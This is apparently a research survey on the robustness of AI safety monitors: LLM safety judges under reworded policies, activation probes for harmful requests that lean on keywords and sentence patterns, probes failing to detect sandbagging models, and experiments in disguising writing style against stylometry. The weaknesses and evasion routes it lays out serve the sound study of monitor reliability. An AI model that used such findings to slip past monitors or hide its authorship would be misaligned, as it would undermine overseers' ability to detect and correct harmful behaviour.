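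A tendency to flag a whole topic would have a similar effect. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that one judge, a Claude Haiku model, marked most answers in one category as unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. Other judges disagreed. A judge with such a blanket rule would probably pass a paraphrase test in that category easily, since rewording an answer doesn't change its topic.

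A useful test therefore checks that the verdict stays the same when a rewrite preserves the meaning and changes when the rewrite alters it. For the second check, Dev and colleagues' harness rewrites an answer so that the correct label reverses while the topic and structure stay much the same. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) apply both checks to the written policy that a judge must enforce, and point out that a judge that ignored the policy would trivially pass the first. They rewrote a policy by changing its syntax, its vocabulary or the position of its exceptions, and kept a rewrite only if three annotators agreed that it preserved the meaning in six respects, including scope and strictness. They also wrote strict and lenient versions that differed in meaning.

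When the policy changed from strict to lenient, the four small judges in the main test changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, as expected, so their verdicts did depend on the policy. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning flipped between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts, after subtracting the rate at which each judge's verdict changed when the same prompt was repeated. Moving the exceptions to the front had the largest effect, with an excess of 9.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength", which seems too harsh given their own numbers.

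Weng and colleagues also tested a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol. It changed 59% of its verdicts when the policy became lenient, always in the right direction. When the policy was reworded but kept its meaning, it flipped no more often than when given the same prompt again. This is the clearest case here of a judge that responds to meaning rather than wording. They still rate it "fragile" because 31% of its flips were on clear cases under equivalent policies, but these flips are probably ordinary noise, since rewording didn't make them more frequent.

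*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found judges less responsive. It tested them in five languages and concluded that instructions mostly cannot move them from their own definition of safety to a different one. A judge may follow a move from strict to lenient more easily than a new definition, because it can keep the same criteria for harm and only raise the threshold for flagging a text. If so, a judge could pass both halves of Weng's test and still apply the wrong standard when an operator's policy differs from the one it learned in training.

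## Whether probes detect harmful intent or telltale words

Probes might depend less on phrasing than guard models do, because a probe starts from the activations of a model that has already processed the text, while a guard model has to work out the meaning itself. Early tests seemed to confirm this, because probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argued that the probes had mostly learned trigger words and sentence patterns. Later work supports much of this criticism but also suggests that activations carry some information about harm that simple word counts miss.

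### How a probe learns to flag requests

To train a probe for harmful requests, researchers record a model's activations at one layer on labelled prompts, either at the last token or averaged over several tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 4,096 numbers per prompt. The probe's score is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, $s=\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}+b$, and by default the probe flags a prompt when the score is above zero.

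A probe's good fit to its training prompts proves little. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on 450 prompts, each represented by 4,096 numbers. With that many numbers per prompt, a linear classifier can usually separate 450 prompts even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore test probes on labelled prompts held back from training, and probes do very well on these too. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured AUCs between 0.996 and 0.999 for probes on four models. AUC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

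If a linear probe separates prompts it has never seen, the language model must already represent some difference between them, because the probe only adds up weighted numbers and can't do much reasoning of its own. It was natural to read such scores as evidence that models encode harmful intent, but the difference could be anything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, which usually come from different sources.

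Many studies take their harmful prompts from the AdvBench dataset and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Llorente-Saguer (2026) points out in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does. A classifier using only the final punctuation separates the two with an AUC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before training, but few shortcuts are this easy to spot. Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's dataset from activations alone, and it was right 89% of the time. Most of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising the source was often enough to get the label right.

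### New datasets, word counts and harmless rewrites

Wang and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful prompts on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, accuracy exceeded 98%. They then trained probes on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests, plus one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on other datasets. The probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of the prompts in Dolly, another collection of ordinary requests, as harmless. But they caught at most 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench, and probes on larger models did no better. Three of the probes caught fewer than 2% of the harmful prompts in each of these two datasets.

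In half of the 28 comparisons, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful prompts. The Llama 3.1 70B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions, for example, flagged 5.4% of Dolly and 0.5% of HarmBench. A cutoff that was too high for the new prompts doesn't easily explain this pattern alone. The pattern would make sense if the probe had learned the form of the prompts, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca largely of instructions. A probe that treated questions as harmful would then fail to flag AdvBench's instructions. This is a guess that Wang and colleagues did not test.

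The probes were compared with naive Bayes classifiers, which combine the frequencies of words and short phrases in the harmful and harmless training prompts. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and scored above 95% on most combinations of datasets. The result shows that a classifier could pass these tests on familiar datasets without understanding harm. It doesn't show that the probes used the same cues, because two classifiers can reach similar scores in different ways.

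Wang and colleagues then tested this more directly. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The Gemma 3 4B probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca still flagged 75.6% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts as harmful (24.4% accuracy). Across all models and datasets, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts.

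Wang and colleagues present this as a drop in accuracy from nearly 100%, which is slightly confusing because the correct answer had changed from harmful to harmless. A probe with 99% accuracy would fall to 1% if it classified every prompt as it had before. The false alarm rate is easier to interpret, and it is high enough to show that most classifications didn't change when the meaning did. But some of the rewrites may have looked suspicious for other reasons. Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use harmless words that resembled the originals, and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money".

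GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to change their sentence patterns. Accuracy recovered to between 82.7% and 100%, so the same harmless requests went from mostly flagged to mostly passed. This is good evidence that sentence patterns mattered. However, the probes might classify prompts as harmless just because GPT-4o phrased them, so paraphrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would have been a useful control.

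Single words mattered too. On the safe prompts in XSTest, such as the question about killing a Python process, the false-positive rate was 40% to 80%.

Changing the type of classifier or using base models without chat training made little difference. The choice of layer mattered a little more. Probes on the first layer, where a model has barely begun to combine words, already scored 94% to 98% on familiar datasets, which again suggests that those tests were easy. On unseen AdvBench prompts, first-layer probes caught 23% to 33%, while middle-layer probes caught 32% to 46%. Wang and colleagues treat these as the same failure, but the later layers did better in all three models they compared.

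Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use this understanding. That may be true, but the questions were about the original prompts, where a model that merely reacted to alarming words would also do well. Asking about the rewritten prompts would have been a better test.

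Their last piece of evidence is a two-dimensional plot in which the harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites overlap. Such a plot shows only the directions in which activations vary most, so it could easily leave out the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Llorente-Saguer found that this direction was almost perpendicular (about 82°) to the main direction of variation among harmless prompts.

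### When the ranking reverses

*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that removing the words that best predict the label (lexical ablation) cut the probes' AUC from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models. The paper attributes this drop to strong reliance on surface cues. But losing those cues alone would leave a probe at chance, with an AUC near 0.5. An AUC below 0.10 means that harmless prompts scored higher than harmful ones more than 90% of the time, so reversing the scores would give an AUC above 0.90.

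Another ICML 2026 paper, *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, tested probes for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The AUC was 0.89 when the text could contain evidence of the behaviour, such as an instruction to underperform. On models trained to sandbag without ever mentioning it, the AUC was 0.51, which is so close to chance that reversing the probes' verdicts would not recover the signal.

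The size of the reversal can be put in more familiar units. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves with the same spread, and the harmful average is $d$ standard deviations higher, then

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.10 gives $d\approx-1.8$, so the harmful prompts would score 1.8 standard deviations lower on average. Chance wouldn't produce a gap like that in a test of reasonable size.

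A weaker cue pointing the other way could produce this reversal. Suppose that without alarming words, harmful prompts score about 0.5 and harmless ones about 1, perhaps because of their length or sentence form. If the alarming words add 4 to a prompt's score, harmful prompts that contain them score about 4.5 and rank above the harmless ones until the words are removed. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so even the small difference that remains can reverse the ranking if it is consistent.

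The editing itself could also explain the result. Deleting words leaves short or vague sentences, and if most of the deletions fall on harmful prompts, the probe may be responding to the damaged text. Or the harmless prompts may have kept alarming words that the harmful ones lost, in which case a pure keyword counter would rank harmful prompts below harmless ones. Deleting the same number of unrelated words from both kinds of prompt would help distinguish these explanations. Only some of them support the paper's description of probes as "sophisticated keyword counters".

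### Training probes to ignore keywords

*The Illusion of Intent* also proposes a remedy, Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains the probe on pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. The reasoning is easiest to see if training compares the two scores directly. For a harmful prompt with activations $\mathbf{x}^{+}$ and its harmless partner with activations $\mathbf{x}^{-}$, the difference is

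$$s^{+}-s^{-}=\mathbf{w}^{\top}(\mathbf{x}^{+}-\mathbf{x}^{-})$$

Anything that contributes equally to both prompts in a pair cancels out, so the probe can't use a shared alarming word to tell them apart. It has to use something else, which may be the meaning but could also be another habit of whoever wrote the pairs. The evidence so far comes from what the paper calls a "preliminary pilot study", in which the method substantially improved robustness on pairs with shared vocabulary. An improvement on prompts that someone else had constructed in a different way would be more convincing.

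*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how a probe combines its evidence. It studies probes that monitor an answer as the model writes it, mainly for help with biological and chemical weapons. Such probes raised false alarms when technical terms appeared in harmless expert discussions, even though earlier developers had added plenty of harmless specialist text to the training data. The paper attributes these false alarms to combination rules that let a few high-scoring tokens dominate.

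One probe averages its scores over windows of 16 tokens, then takes the mean of the eight highest windows. Training also penalises uneven scores on harmless exchanges. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this method improved detection by 35.55% relative to strong baselines. However, neighbouring windows overlap, so one extreme token can still raise all eight. A harmless text full of technical terms could also produce several high-scoring windows.

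### Where probes beat the words

The best evidence against the keyword explanation comes from Tsatsos, who trained probes on XSTest itself. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, including figurative language, historical events and words with two meanings. Its 200 unsafe prompts use the same alarming words in requests that a model should refuse. Tsatsos repeatedly held out one type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterpart, trained probes on the rest and tested them on the held-out prompts.

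For comparison, Tsatsos trained the same kind of classifier on the text alone. A classifier using counts of single words had an AUC of 0.679, and one using prompt length had 0.508. The best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, had 0.728. The probes' AUCs were 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that, and the probes did better on all eight held-out groups for all four models.

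The second test used OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal. Tsatsos took 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation judged safe, and 655 that it judged toxic, then added 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions. The AUCs in the table measure how well each probe separates the toxic prompts from the safe ones that sound harmful. The percentages use each probe's default threshold of zero.

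| Classifier | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Alarming but harmless prompts flagged | Ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% | 0% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | | | |

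On OR-Bench, the probes' advantage over the text-only classifier ranged from 0.20 for the largest model to 0.03 for Llama, where the margins of error overlap. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that only sounded harmful. Some of these prompts may be mislabeled, since OR-Bench's labels come from its moderation process and not from an independent standard of harm. Still, the results are consistent with probes responding partly to how harmful a prompt sounds.

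The choice of harmless prompts greatly affected the results. When Tsatsos compared the same toxic prompts with ordinary Alpaca instructions, every probe's AUC was between 0.944 and 0.998, which alone would make the problem look nearly solved.

Wang and colleagues got some of their most damaging results for probes on XSTest, while Tsatsos got the most encouraging ones on the same benchmark. Their training data probably explains the difference. Wang's probes were trained on datasets in which alarming words mostly signalled harm, whereas Tsatsos's were trained on prompts in which those words appeared in both harmful and harmless examples, so the probes could not rely on them. This suggests that activations contain information beyond vocabulary, but that a probe uses that information only when its training data requires it.

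### A bad threshold or a missing signal

Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, while Tsatsos mainly reports AUC, which needs no threshold. A probe can have a perfect AUC and still fail at a fixed threshold. If new harmless prompts all score −3 and new harmful ones all score −1, the AUC is perfect, but a threshold of 0 catches none of the harmful prompts. A threshold of −2 would catch them all. If both groups instead have the same spread of scores around −2, no threshold can separate them.

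Tsatsos's probes had both problems to some degree. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, because those prompts scored lower. The probes also ranked prompts less accurately, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84, but still did better than chance.

Fomin found something similar with 18 datasets, leaving out each one in turn, training on the rest and testing on the one left out. AUC over all the held-out prompts fell to between 0.83 and 0.92. At its default threshold, the Llama 3.1 8B probe caught only 42.8% of HarmBench prompts. In a similar test on the same model, David and Fomin (*Prompted to Discriminate*, 2026) measured an AUC of about 0.81 for HarmBench against a pool of harmless prompts. So the probe missed most HarmBench prompts even though it still ranked them above harmless ones fairly well.

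Llorente-Saguer's results look better still. A direction learned from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, without final punctuation, separated unseen HarmBench and JailbreakBench prompts from harmless ones with average AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98. This held even when the harmless prompts came from XSTest. This is evidence of transfer, but the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so differences in form and vocabulary could have helped separate them. The comparisons with random directions and with how predictable the text was don't rule that out.

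An operator can correct a threshold without examples of new attacks by setting it at the score that only 1% of harmless traffic exceeds. But a high AUC doesn't guarantee that many harmful prompts will score above that threshold. On Llorente-Saguer's prompts, the guard model ShieldGemma 9B had an AUC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of the harmful ones at this false-positive rate. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that its best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases in unfamiliar datasets, compared with 55% for the best language model.

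*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found that ordinary typing errors barely changed a probe's AUC but reduced detection at a 1% false-positive rate from 97.4% to 85.4%. Resetting the threshold alone did not restore detection.

### What a fair test needs

A probe's score means little without the score of a text-only classifier trained and tested on the same prompts. The text-only classifier should be reasonably strong, and the comparison should include unfamiliar datasets, since both classifiers may do well on familiar ones. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared the two on a different task, predicting which capabilities a request requires. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, its probes reached 79% accuracy, while classifiers using short phrases or sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning from a separate model) reached about 62%. Probes can therefore outperform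 stronger baselines than word counts, but none of the harm studies above compares them with sentence embeddings.

The harmful and harmless prompts used to test a probe should share vocabulary, and Wang's rewriting experiment suggests that they should also share sentence patterns. XSTest's prompts share vocabulary by design. Prompts with shared words are also useful for training, but if the probe then improves on the same type of pair, it may only have learned how the pairs were written.

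Researchers need new datasets because removing the shortcuts they know about is not enough. When Fomin removed identified shortcuts from one classifier, its AUC fell by only 0.1 points on a scale of 100, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts caused the poor transfer. None of seven standard remedies closed the transfer gap. One remedy, erasing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source dataset, raised accuracy by 21 points on one held-out dataset but lowered it by 34 on another. This suggests that information about source partly overlaps with information about harm.

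A probe can also transfer better to new datasets without clear evidence that it is responding more to harmfulness itself. David and Fomin added an instruction to classify the prompt just before the probe took its reading, which raised average AUC on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points. For two of the three models, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin therefore do not claim that the probe detects actual harmfulness.

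Tsatsos's study, which uses a text-only baseline, shared vocabulary and a new dataset, comes closest to a fair test. It found that probes do read more than words, but only partly. Even a clear success would not show that probes detect intent, because killing a process and killing a person are different requests, and a probe can separate them by content. To test for intent, researchers would need prompts like the network administrator's and the intruder's, where the request is the same and only the surrounding context differs.

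## How well people can disguise their writing style

Stylometrists have studied what happens when writers deliberately change their style, a case that most tests of monitors leave out. Their experiments show that people with no training can evade standard methods of identifying authors, although the most quoted figures exaggerate the effect of the disguise itself.

### How stylometry identifies an author

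Much of stylometry relies on function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", which carry little meaning of their own and appear in texts on any subject. Writers use them at different rates and rarely notice. *Detecting Stylistic Deception* (Juola, 2012) describes Mosteller and Wallace's 1964 study of the *Federalist Papers* as the most cited example. The papers are anonymous essays from the late 18th century in favour of the American Constitution. Mosteller and Wallace compared the rates of about thirty function words to work out who had written the disputed essays.

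Burrows's Delta, named after the literary scholar John Burrows, turns such rates into a distance between texts. For each of the $n$ most frequent words in a collection, let $f_i(D)$ be the rate of word $i$ in text $D$, and let $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ be the mean and standard deviation of that rate across the collection. The standardised rate is

$$z_i(D)=\frac{f_i(D)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

and the distance between a disputed text $D$ and the known writing of author $A$ is

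$$\Delta(D,A)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i(D)-z_i(A)\right|$$

The candidate with the smallest Delta is the best guess. Here is an invented example with three words and two candidates, using rates per thousand words:

| Word | Mean | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 70 | 65 | 68 |
| of | 30 | 5 | 27 | 30 | 29 |
| but | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6.5 | 4 |

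In raw counts, B looks closer to the disputed text, with differences of 2, 2 and 2 against A's 5, 3 and 0.5. But the rate of "the" varies a lot between texts and the rate of "but" hardly varies, so a difference of 2 means much more for "but". Dividing each difference by that word's standard deviation gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 for A, and 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0 for B. The averages are a Delta of 0.53 for A and 0.87 for B, so the method picks A. Real applications typically compare a hundred words or more.

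Delta always finds a nearest candidate, even if the true author isn't on the list. Authorship verification avoids this problem by testing separately whether each candidate wrote the text.

Other methods count short sequences of characters. The word "there" contains three sequences of three letters, or trigrams: "the", "her" and "ere". In the studies that Gröndahl and Asokan reviewed, short character sequences did consistently well, probably partly because they indirectly reflect many other features, including function words. They are also plentiful in short texts, where a given grammatical construction may be rare. But they also reflect the topic, since an essay about gardens will contain "gar" and "den" many times.

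Under good conditions, these methods are very accurate. The survey *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023) cites accuracy above 90% with 50 candidates, from a few thousand words of known writing. In the largest attempt that Gröndahl and Asokan describe, a classifier picked the right blogger out of 100,000 about 20% of the time, compared with 0.001% for random guessing. In 2013, Juola and Peter Millican used stylometry to name J.K. Rowling as the likely author of a pseudonymous novel, and she later confirmed it.

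The known and disputed texts have to be comparable, though. Wang's survey lists genre, register and even how the writer entered the text among the conditions that should roughly match. Gröndahl and Asokan describe a study that grouped the writing of 1,000 authors by style and found only 16 clusters, with no clear separation between individuals. One would expect this if style depends partly on the occasion, as it does in Grieve's account of register.

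### Two experiments with untrained writers

*Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques* (Brennan and Greenstadt, 2009) describes an experiment in which 15 people tried to avoid being identified by their writing. Each supplied about 5,000 words of formal writing, such as school essays and work reports, and then wrote two new passages of 500 words. In the first, they described their neighbourhood while hiding their style, without advice on how to do it. In the second, they narrated their day in the third person while imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy, after reading an extract from *The Road*. The participants knew nothing about stylometry and spent about 30 to 40 minutes on the disguises.

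Brennan and Greenstadt tested three classifiers. The first compared word lengths, letters and punctuation, the second was a neural network that used nine simple measures such as average sentence length, and the third used the writer's choice of synonyms. On ordinary writing by two to five candidate authors, their accuracy averaged 95%, 78.5% and 92%. When people hid their style, all three dropped to roughly chance. When people imitated McCarthy, the classifiers named the true author less than 5% of the time on average and attributed between 68% and 91% of the passages to McCarthy, depending on the classifier.

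*Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) repeated the experiment with 45 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It tested sets of up to 40 candidate authors and replaced the first classifier with a stronger one that used 557 features, including 403 function words. The paper's title is now the usual name for using a deceptive style to mislead stylometric analysis.

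When people hid their style, the two weaker classifiers did no better than chance, but the strongest one still beat chance. Imitations passed as McCarthy's at most 67% of the time, and the strongest classifier was generally half as likely as the others to misattribute them. Brennan and colleagues summarise the effect of hiding as a reduction to random guessing, which is true only of the two weaker classifiers. The range of 68% to 91% for imitation comes from the smaller, earlier study, which did not include the strongest classifier.

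The third strategy in the 2012 study was round-trip translation, in which software translates a text into another language and back. It did little to hide the author. A single round trip through German or Japanese with Google Translate lowered the accuracy of the two classifiers that used the nine simple measures from about 65% to between 44% and 59%. The synonym classifier started at 84.5% and never fell below 75%, even when the text passed through both languages. Translation also damaged the meaning. One line from *The Road* reads "Just remember that the things you put into your head are there forever". After passing through both languages, it began "You are dead, that there always is set".

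Many participants said they had "dumbed down" their writing to hide their style, and their texts did have shorter sentences and simpler words. It is harder to tell how well the imitators did, because neither study asked people to write the same story in their own style. McCarthy was the only novelist among the candidates, and everyone else had supplied formal prose. A third-person story about getting out of bed might resemble *The Road* more than it resembles a work report, even if its author wasn't trying to imitate anyone.

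### What a control group adds

Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, reanalysed the 2012 data and then repeated the experiment with new people. The reanalysis gave much the same results as the original. With 40 candidate authors, the strongest classifier correctly identified the author of 82% of ordinary passages, but its accuracy dropped steeply for both kinds of manual disguise.

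The 82% accuracy on undisguised passages depended partly on their subjects. Brennan and colleagues split each person's old documents into passages of about 500 words, trained the classifier on most of them and tested it on the rest. Two passages from the same essay on tax law share a lot of vocabulary, so the classifier could often identify the author from the subject. It could not do this with the disguised passages, which were about new subjects. The drop in accuracy therefore combines the effect of the disguise with the effect of changing the subject.

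To separate them, Wang and colleagues collected essays in 2019 from 65 people, who each described their neighbourhood. They randomly assigned 27 people to hide their style, 17 to imitate McCarthy, and 21 to a control group with no instruction about style. They also ran the control group's essays through round-trip translation. The table shows how often, in percent, the strongest classifier from 2012 identified the correct author.

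| | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Control group | 48.9 | 36.6 | 30.2 |
| Hiding one's style | 29.4 | 14.0 | 4.3 |
| Imitating McCarthy | 34.5 | 21.5 | |
| Translation through Japanese | 34.8 | 23.6 | 19.6 |
| Translation through German | 38.9 | 26.5 | 22.6 |
| Translation through both | 39.7 | 28.9 | 23.6 |

With ten candidates, the classifier identified 37% of people who did not try to disguise their style. On the 2012 participants' old writing, it was right 82% of the time with forty candidates, which is a harder task. The two groups were different people, but they were recruited in much the same way and tested with much the same classifier. Writing about a new subject on a new occasion therefore probably explains a loss of at least 45 percentage points, while hiding one's style explains a further 23.

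Disguise still works well by this measure. Random guessing among ten candidates would be right 10% of the time. The classifier beat guessing by about 27 percentage points for the control group, but by only 4 for people who hid their style. Hiding therefore removed about 85% of the classifier's advantage, and imitation removed about 57%. The original study was right that untrained people can defeat standard stylometry, but the method they defeated was much less accurate on new subjects than the original baseline suggested.

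These figures come from few people. With 20 candidates, 30.2% is about six correct attributions and 4.3% is about one. Wang and colleagues report that every comparison with the control group is statistically significant, but their tests compare repeated random draws from the same few dozen writers, which doesn't provide evidence about other writers.

Hiding worked better than imitation this time, whereas imitation had worked better in the original experiments. Wang and colleagues suggest that people vary in skill, or that it is easier to sound like McCarthy when narrating a day than when describing a neighbourhood. The second explanation fits the suspicion that the story format partly explains the original results. However, the replication didn't measure how often the classifier attributed the imitations to McCarthy, so it doesn't test the figure of 68% to 91%.

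### Whether a disguise gives itself away

An investigator who can't identify an author may still be able to tell that the author is disguising their style. Also in 2012, Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt trained a classifier to sort passages into ordinary writing, hidden style and imitation (*Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*). The texts came from 68 people, who were given the same assignments as in the earlier experiments. The classifier's F-measure, which combines the share of its flags that were correct with the share of cases it caught, was 96.6% overall, 89.5% for hidden style and 85% for imitation.

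The overall figure overstates how well disguised writing was detected, because most of the passages were ordinary. A simpler version with only nine features scored 89% overall but caught only 33% of the passages written to hide the writer's style and 44% of the imitations.

Juola tried a simpler method on the 12-author collection from the first experiment. It counted character trigrams and labelled each new text "honest" or "deceptive" to match the most similar training text. On writing by three people who were not in the training data, it labelled five of six disguised texts and 22 of 28 honest ones correctly. That is better than chance, but six of its eleven flags were false alarms. If only one text in a hundred were disguised, the same rates would produce about 25 false alarms for every correct flag.

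Both detectors may have learned to recognise the writing assignment rather than the disguise. In these collections, every passage in which a writer hid their style describes a neighbourhood, and every imitation narrates a day in the third person, whereas the ordinary texts cover many subjects. In the study by Afroz and colleagues, the features that best identified hidden style included "near" and "theres", and those that best identified imitation included "she", "he" and "herself". Anyone describing their day in the third person will write "she" or "he", whether or not they are imitating someone.

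Afroz and colleagues considered and rejected this explanation. Their classifier did about as well without features tied to content, and they regard function words as independent of content. But pronouns are function words, and here the instructions dictated them. Juola was surprised that one person's imitation of McCarthy resembled other people's disguised writing more than McCarthy's own, and concluded that people have fairly similar ideas about how to write unlike themselves. The shared assignments are a simpler explanation. The control essays from the replication would test this well, because a real detector of disguise shouldn't flag people who describe their neighbourhood in their usual style.

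The detector did worse on texts from outside the experiment. When Afroz and colleagues applied it to winning entries from contests for imitating Hemingway and Faulkner, it identified only 57.1% as imitations. They also tried it on "A Gay Girl in Damascus", a blog by Thomas MacMaster, an American man posing as a Syrian woman called Amina. The detector flagged 14% of the posts, a rate they treat as no better than random error.

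Ordinary authorship attribution did better on the blog. The candidates were MacMaster, his wife and "Amina", whose style the classifier learned from earlier forum posts that MacMaster had written in her name. It attributed 54% of the blog posts to MacMaster. On the forum, he had kept the two styles so distinct that the classifier attributed none of Amina's posts to him. Afroz and colleagues conclude that a disguise is hard to keep up for long, which is plausible but rests on one case.

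Software that disguises a text may also leave traces. Gröndahl and Asokan found two studies that looked for them. One identified, with 91% accuracy, which service had translated a text, and the other recognised the output of a paraphrasing tool with 86% to 95% accuracy. They object that the studies covered only a few methods of disguise, and that each detector depended on knowing the method in advance. They doubt that disguised texts in general have anything in common. Their objection was about machine-altered text, but it applies equally to the detectors of manual disguise, whose training data included only one imitated author and one assignment per strategy.

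Even a perfect detector of disguised writing would show only that the writer wanted to avoid recognition, not why. Juola points out that whistleblowers and activists need to hide their identity, as do kidnappers and terrorists.

### What disguise costs the writer

Gröndahl and Asokan consider disguising writing by hand too laborious to be a general solution, because people have to do it again for every text. In their 2019 review, most automatic methods either changed too little to hide the author or changed so much that they damaged the meaning. In a 2016 competition, one system changed at most one word per sentence. It preserved most of the meaning, though it did replace "machine" with "car", and it fooled authorship verification software in only 14% to 25% of cases. The most effective system succeeded in 36% to 49% of cases, but its output was practically unreadable.

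A later neural system turned "because i do care" into "because they don't care", which hides the author by changing what the author said. Human rewriters did better in one study, where texts reworded by paid strangers scored 4.29 out of 5 for readability and texts that software translated through nine languages scored 2.8. But a writer who wants to stay anonymous takes a risk by showing the original to strangers.

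Translation software has improved since most of those studies, which predate Google's switch to neural networks in 2016. Wang and colleagues inspected their translated essays and found that drastic changes in meaning were rare and often came from misspellings or odd phrasing in the original. For instance, a "T-bar installator" became "T-bar information". Some misspellings also remained unchanged, which could expose a writer who habitually misspells the same words.

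Translation through Japanese lowered accuracy from 36.6% to 23.6% with ten candidates, almost as much as imitation did. This is the replication's cleanest comparison, because it uses the same people's essays before and after translation. The drop also suggests that Brennan and colleagues dismissed a method that has since become useful. However, Gröndahl and Asokan cite a 2018 study in which neural translation lowered a classifier's score from 90% to 81% at the lowest, so the benefit probably depends on the classifier and the texts.

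Wang and colleagues recommend testing paraphrases by large language models next. These models can reword a text fluently without translating it into another language and back, though they may replace the writer's habits with recognisable patterns of their own.

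## How much of a language model's own style survives rewriting

People can hide many of their writing habits, and a language model can help. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, had Gemini 4 Argon reword anonymous peer reviews to make the reviewers harder to recognise. Two current models could name the reviewer from the text alone in about 41% of cases before the rewording and about 15% afterwards. But the rewording model has its own writing habits, and these may be harder to remove.

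Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how recognisable a language model's style is. They gave the same prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), collected 11,000 answers from each, and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model to name the source. It was right on 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with 20% for guessing. Closely related models were harder to tell apart. Accuracy for four sizes of Qwen 2.5 was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

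### Where the habits are

To find out which features of the answers revealed which model wrote them, Sun and colleagues altered the answers in different ways and trained a new classifier on each version. The table shows how often these classifiers identified the right model.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1 |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1 |
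| The same words in random order | 88.9 |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1 |
| Formatting only, with a placeholder for the text | 73.1 |
| Paraphrase by another language model | 91.4 |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8 |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1 |

Word choice alone is nearly enough to identify a model. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "such as", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". Even common words like "the" and "of" differed in frequency between models, as they do between human authors. Formatting alone was also a strong clue, because each model uses headings, lists and bold text differently.

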